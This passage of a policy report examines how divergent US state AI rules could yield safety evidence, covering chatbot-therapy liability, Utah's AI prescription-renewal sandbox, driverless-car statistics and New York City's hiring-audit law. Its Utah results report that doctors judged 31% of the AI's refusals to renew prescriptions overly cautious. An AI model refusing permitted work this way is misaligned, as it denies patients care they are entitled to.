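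Illinois would struggle to fine the company. The act forbids offering therapy to the public in the state, and a company that blocks users in Illinois can fairly say it made no such offer there. Any fine would go to the regulator anyway. The woman breaks no law by using the chatbot, since the act applies to providers.

She could sue for negligence or for a defective product. The company would answer that she got around its block and had read its disclaimers. Ash's disclaimers, for example, state that it cannot give medical advice and that using it creates no professional-patient relationship, according to a document published by the FDA, the federal regulator of medical products. Illinois reduces damages by the injured person's share of the blame, so she would collect $18,000 if a jury put 40% of the blame on her, and nothing if it put more than half on her. Her case would be much stronger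 if she had told the chatbot that she lived in Chicago, or paid with a card registered there, because the company would have had reason to know that its block had failed. Utah's shield would probably not help the company much, as courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened. She might still have to sue in the company's home state, because an Illinois court may lack power over a company that tried to block users there.

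The answer changes with the way she reaches the advice.

| How she gets it | Could Illinois fine anyone? | Whom could she sue? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN to an app that blocks Illinois | Probably not | The app's maker | She evaded the block |
| A general chatbot | Not unless someone offers it as therapy | Its developer | Proving that the advice came from a defect or carelessness |
| A foreign site that ignores the ban | Yes, the site | The site | Collecting the money |
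| An open-weight model on her own computer | Probably not | Whoever released or adapted the model | She ran it herself |

The foreign site breaks the law most clearly and is perhaps the worst one for a user to be harmed by. Brown and colleagues note that states such as Florida have begun to sue XVideos and its sister site, years after the first age-verification law. A therapy site with a few thousand users would attract less attention.

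The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained file for anyone to download. If she runs the model on her laptop, no company can see where she is or switch it off, and it updates only if she installs the update. The developer offered a general tool, not therapy. A hobbyist who adapted the model and posted it as a therapist might have broken the Illinois act, but may be anonymous and is unlikely to have $30,000. The law is unsettled on whether a published model is a product, which would make its developer liable for defects. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI to proceed, but that company ran an app with customers. A court could well treat a downloaded file differently, and she would then pay the whole bill unless she could prove that the developer had been careless in releasing it.

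## What must hold for different rules to produce safety knowledge?

Governments can learn about safety from different rules when they measure harm in the same way, have a baseline for comparison, pool their data and can stop a trial that goes badly. The harm must also stay where the rule applies, or it will affect the places used for comparison. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals meets some of these conditions, while New York City's law on hiring software meets almost none.

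The idea of learning from different state rules predates AI law. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a "single courageous state" could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2012) identifies two assumptions behind this argument, that states will experiment even though they could wait for others' results and that they are similar enough to use each other's findings.

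### Waiting for someone else to go first

Rose-Ackerman (1980) challenged the first assumption in *Risk Taking and Reelection*. A governor who tries a risky policy takes the blame if it fails, while governors elsewhere can copy it at little risk if it succeeds. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have reason to wait, and fifty states may try fewer new ideas than their number suggests.

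Suppose two neighbouring states want a protocol for AI prescription renewals but disagree slightly about how often a doctor should check the software. A working protocol is worth $10 million to a state if it is the state's preferred version, and $1 million less for each step away from that version. The two states' preferred versions are one step apart. Testing a version costs $3 million and succeeds half the time, and either state can copy a version that worked in the other.

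| What the states do | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tests its favourite; B waits | $2.0m | $4.5m | $6.5m |
| Both test their favourites | $4.25m | $4.25m | $8.5m |
| A tests a version further from B's favourite; B tests its own | $3.625m | $3.875m | $7.5m |

The states' combined payoff is highest if both run tests, because each can use the other's result if its own test fails. But once A is testing its favourite, B expects $4.5 million from waiting and only $4.25 million from testing, so it waits, though A would also have preferred to wait while B tested.

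The 2015 published version of Callander and Harstad's paper shows how a state might respond. A can make its protocol less useful to B, so that B has to run its own test. If A tests a version 2.5 steps from B's favourite, copying it would be worth only $7.5 million to B, and B does slightly better by testing. A ends up with a protocol it likes less, but it gains from B's test. In the full model, the states would do best by moving their experiments closer together, so that each could use the other's results, but when each decides for itself, the experiments move further apart.

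States show little sign of designing AI laws this way. Most new laws on companion chatbots borrow from California's and New York's, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. States whose rules differ widely, such as Colorado and Texas on hiring, seem to differ because their legislators want different things. Whatever the motive, the results of their rules are hard to combine.

Rose-Ackerman's objection is also weaker for AI than for many policies, because politicians can gain from being first. Utah's commerce department advertises its programme as a first in the nation. Companies also bring the ideas and pay much of the cost. Doctronic, the company behind the prescription pilot, approached Utah, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This creates a different bias, since companies volunteer to test looser rules but have no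 reason to test stricter ones. A state that wants to know whether a stricter rule would prevent harm has to impose it and measure the result itself.

### Do states copy what works?

Even a good experiment helps other states only if they pay attention to its result. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which the federal government helps states insure children in families that earn too much for Medicaid. For each pair of states in each year from 1998 to 2001, he checked whether one had changed its programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to imitate successful programmes than failing ones. Evidence of success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and more for changes made by legislatures than by agencies.

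The programme was an unusually good place to look for states learning from each other. Every state ran a version of it with federal money, and national surveys counted uninsured children the same way everywhere. A legislator in Ohio could therefore see whether Indiana's version was working. No comparable count exists for most harm from AI agents.

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examines 602 state policies from the past seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictors of whether a state adopted a policy were adoption by nearby states and adoption by states whose voters had similar preferences. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control, and policies have spread faster. The paper's 2022 draft found that party control mattered even after accounting for voters' political preferences, so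 similarities among voters alone did not explain the pattern.

Neither pattern proves that states ignore evidence. Neighbours may copy each other because they learn from each other, compete or have similar problems, and states run by the same party may trust each other's evaluations. But if party now matters more than results, legislatures may overlook successful policies in states run by the other party, such as a trial in Republican Utah or a rule in Democratic California.

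Companion-chatbot laws have spread across party lines, but too fast for states to learn from the earliest ones. States were copying California's law within months of its taking effect in January 2026, before anyone could have known whether it protected children.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

The worst harms are rare, so a single state may see too few of them to learn anything. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers.

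If cars kill *r* people per mile on average, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). An observer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r* once that chance falls to 5%, which happens when:

*n* = 3 / *r*

With *r* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo's 270 million miles to June 2026 are therefore close to the minimum, even before any comparison of states' rules.

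If cars drove the 275 million miles evenly across ten states that did not share data, each state would have 27.5 million miles. With no deaths, a state could rule out only a death rate above 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

The states could also miss a serious problem. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, each state would expect 0.6 deaths and have a 55% chance of seeing none, so five or six of the ten would probably record no deaths. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, about seven would. No state could tell the two cases apart from its own count. If the ten states pooled their counts, they would expect six deaths in the first case and three in the second, and the chance of seeing none in the first case would be about one in 400.

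Regulators can learn faster from more common events. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 4.5 million miles, so 13.5 million miles without one would support the same kind of conclusion about those crashes. Near misses and traffic violations are even more common, but they are only a rough guide to deaths, because a car can stop at every red light and still respond badly after hitting someone.

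Comparing rules takes more data than judging a car's safety, because it requires enough miles in both the strict and the lenient states. The same calculation applies to software, with conversations or prescriptions instead of miles.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to study AI and run a regulatory sandbox. The office and the agency that normally regulates an activity can together relax a state rule for one company and one product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. State law requires the office to audit participants and report its findings to a legislative committee each year.

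Doctronic's agreement with Utah lets the company's AI renew licensed clinicians' existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. In return, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients can still sue. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

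The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy itself and doctors check them afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepts and refuses and how often doctors agree with it. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

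In May 2026 the office published results from the first five months:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases.
- Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information, and a second doctor then reviewed the case.
- In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate, given what the AI had gathered.
- When the AI declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and called it overly cautious in the other 31%.

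Utah's Office of AI Policy said after about three months that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that outside testers found possible vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

These results are encouraging, because a doctor checked every case and most of the errors were on the cautious side. But they come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each case from information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not have known to ask either, and both would have made the same mistake.

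It is also hard to say whether 91% agreement is good without knowing how often doctors disagree with each other. If two doctors reviewing the same requests disagree 10% of the time, the AI is doing about as well as a colleague, but if they disagree 2% of the time, it is doing much worse. The Utah Office of AI Policy expects companies to publish this comparison (*Regulatory Relief Process*). An even better test would compare missed doses and hospital visits between patients who use the AI and similar patients who renew through a clinic. Doctronic's claim that difficulty getting prescriptions contributes to many preventable deaths is plausible, but agreement rates cannot show whether the AI prevents any.

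Originally, the whole pilot could move to phase two after 250 prescriptions, little more than one for each drug. The state has since fixed this weakness by requiring 250 for each group of drugs, but that is still a small number for detecting rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously harmed a patient, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such case in 250. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 renewals without a case.

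Utah set a stricter test for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI that was right only 97% of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. The same Utah office runs the similar Doctronic trial, but the two trials' results are hard to compare. Doctronic's 91% and Legion's 98% may not measure the same thing, because a trial may or may not count a doctor's request for more information as a disagreement.

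### Who could stop the Utah trial?

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it was running, and on 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request.

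The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That is a good argument for phase one, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases. The board can only advise, and the office that can stop the pilot also set it up. Since then, the office and the board have formed a joint working group, and the office has removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list.

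The office meanwhile expanded the programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported three new pilots in October that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. One company may now diagnose and treat mild acne, which is a bigger step than renewing a prescription a doctor has already written.

Utah has also begun turning the experiment into law. On 24 November the office and a state representative published a draft bill for the 2027 session (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). Under the bill, a doctor who checks only a sample of the AI's decisions, or checks them after they reach the patient, would not be giving "meaningful review". Systems that act without such review could operate only under a sandbox agreement, so phases two and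 three of Doctronic's pilot would have to stay in the sandbox. Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its decision could be sued for malpractice as if they were a health care provider.

The draft shows that a sandbox can inform legislation, but legislators may vote before they have results from the phases that matter most. Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it in its seventh month.

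### New York City's hiring audits

New York City regulated existing software instead of admitting new software to a trial. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that score or rank job candidates and substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

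The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If thousands of employers had published these ratios, researchers could have seen which tools treated applicants most evenly.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the real decision can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it need not tell anyone.

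Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have dropped the tool or decided that the law did not apply. The 18 audits don't show which explanation is correct, or how recruiters without the software would have treated the same applicants.

Enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department.

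After more than two years under its bias audit law, New York City could not tell other governments whether the audits make hiring fairer. A state that copied the law because New York had it, or rejected it because it "failed", would have little evidence for its decision.

### Five conditions

The conditions follow from these cases. The table also applies them to driverless taxis, whose crash reports are the best data on any AI agent.

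| Condition | Driverless taxis | Utah's renewals | New York City's hiring audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable outcomes | Crashes yes; miles and near misses often no | Partly; benchmarks differ between pilots | Same ratios, but few employers publish them |
| Known comparison group | Human drivers | Reviewing doctors; no untreated or clinic patients | None |
| Pooled reports | Federal crash database | One state office | Scattered across employers' websites |
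| Power to stop | Strong in California | Strong, but held by the office running the trial | Fines |
| Local harm | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

To compare outcomes, governments need the same definition of a harmful event and the same denominator, such as miles driven or prescriptions renewed. A state learns little from a count of ten bad renewals unless it knows whether they came from 1,000 renewals or 100,000.

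Measuring a rule's effect requires a known comparison group, because states differ in many ways besides their AI rules. Suppose reports of harmful chatbot advice fall from 40 to 25 per million conversations after a state adopts a safety rule. If they fall from 38 to 33 over the same period in a similar state without the rule, better software or some other change probably explains about 5 of the first state's drop of 15, leaving roughly 10 that can be attributed to the rule.

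States need to pool their reports because detecting rare harms takes more cases than most states can produce alone. Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have sandboxes, according to Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm. If each of the four states recorded 750 renewals by the same system without serious harm, together they could rule out a serious-harm rate above one in 1,000, while each alone could rule out only a rate above one in 250.

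**Power to stop.** A trial is easier to justify if someone can end it quickly, and officials are more likely to approve a risky trial if they know they can stop it. Whoever holds that power should not depend on the trial's success. Utah's office has a public interest in safety, but canceling its best-known project would embarrass it. Letting the medical board pause a pilot for 30 days would reduce that problem, though a board of doctors also has an interest in keeping work for doctors.

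**Local harm.** Brandeis described state experiments as "without risk to the rest of the country," and learning from different state rules depends on that condition. If Utah's rules let a chatbot reach patients in Illinois, those patients share the risk and are no longer a clean comparison group. Driverless taxis and prescriptions tied to a verified Utah patient mostly meet this condition. A general-purpose model that anyone can download does not, so states cannot safely test competing rules on it by waiting to see which one leads to a disaster.

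### What would supply the conditions, and what it would cost

A federal floor with shared incident reporting would do the most to produce safety knowledge. Congress could require companies to report the same events, with the same denominators, to one database that every state can read, while letting states keep setting different safety rules. Some of the bills before Congress would require incident reports, but mostly about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Collecting reports of chatbots that harm patients or cars that enter closed lanes would require a separate and much broader system.

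Such a system would require companies to collect the data, which would burden small ones most. A company that reports honestly can look more dangerous than one that hides its failures, so the government would have to audit reports and punish omissions, as NHTSA did with Cruise. Detailed reports can also expose trade secrets or patients' information. Aviation handles part of this problem by having NASA collect confidential reports of near misses from pilots, who get some protection from penalties. This encourages reporting, but the public learns less about which airline was involved.

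From 28 December, federal rules will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic. But Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before using a tool. If only Utah's hospitals have it, nobody can use it to compare tools across states.

States could also agree on a common reporting form without Congress. They already copy statutes from one another, and copying a form is easier. But each state would be tempted to rely on other states' inspectors instead of paying for its own, and the states with the most lenient rules may be the least interested in collecting data, even though theirs would be the most useful for comparison.

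Federal grants could make states less likely to wait instead of testing. In the earlier example, B waited because testing would have left it $250,000 worse off. Giving each state slightly more than that would lead both to test their favourite versions, raising their total gain by $2 million for about $500,000 of public money. Real officials do not know these amounts, so they would sometimes pay for trials that states would have run anyway. Congress could limit the waste by paying only after a state publishes its results, including bad ones.

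The federal government could also run the experiments itself. Cai and Treisman (2007) point out in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that a central government can try different policies in different regions. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, did this in 2016 when it randomly chose 67 metropolitan areas to test a new way of paying for hip and knee replacements. Random selection solves the comparison problem better than any sandbox, because places do not choose whether to take part. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft health bill would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical task by itself. If Medicare chose the regions at random, its claims records could show hospital visits and costs in the same form for every region. The drawback is less variety, since one agency would choose which ideas to test, and it could drop a promising trial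 for political reasons.

In Callander and Harstad's remedy, states experiment first, and the central government later makes one of the successful policies the common rule. Each state then has a reason to design a policy that others could accept, because a more extreme version is unlikely to be chosen. Callander calls for a "clumsy central government" that can nudge states in the same direction without dictating much, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015).

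A federal ceiling that arrives before the experiments, like the three-year freeze in June's draft Great American AI Act, would settle on a rule while the evidence for it is thin. If the ceiling arrives too late, companies keep paying to comply with different rules after the differences have stopped producing useful evidence. Congress could tie the timing to evidence, for example by requiring an agency to recommend a national rule once several states have reported results on a set number of prescriptions or miles. But Congress would still have to act on the recommendation, and companies that had adapted to a state rule that wasn't chosen would have to adapt again.
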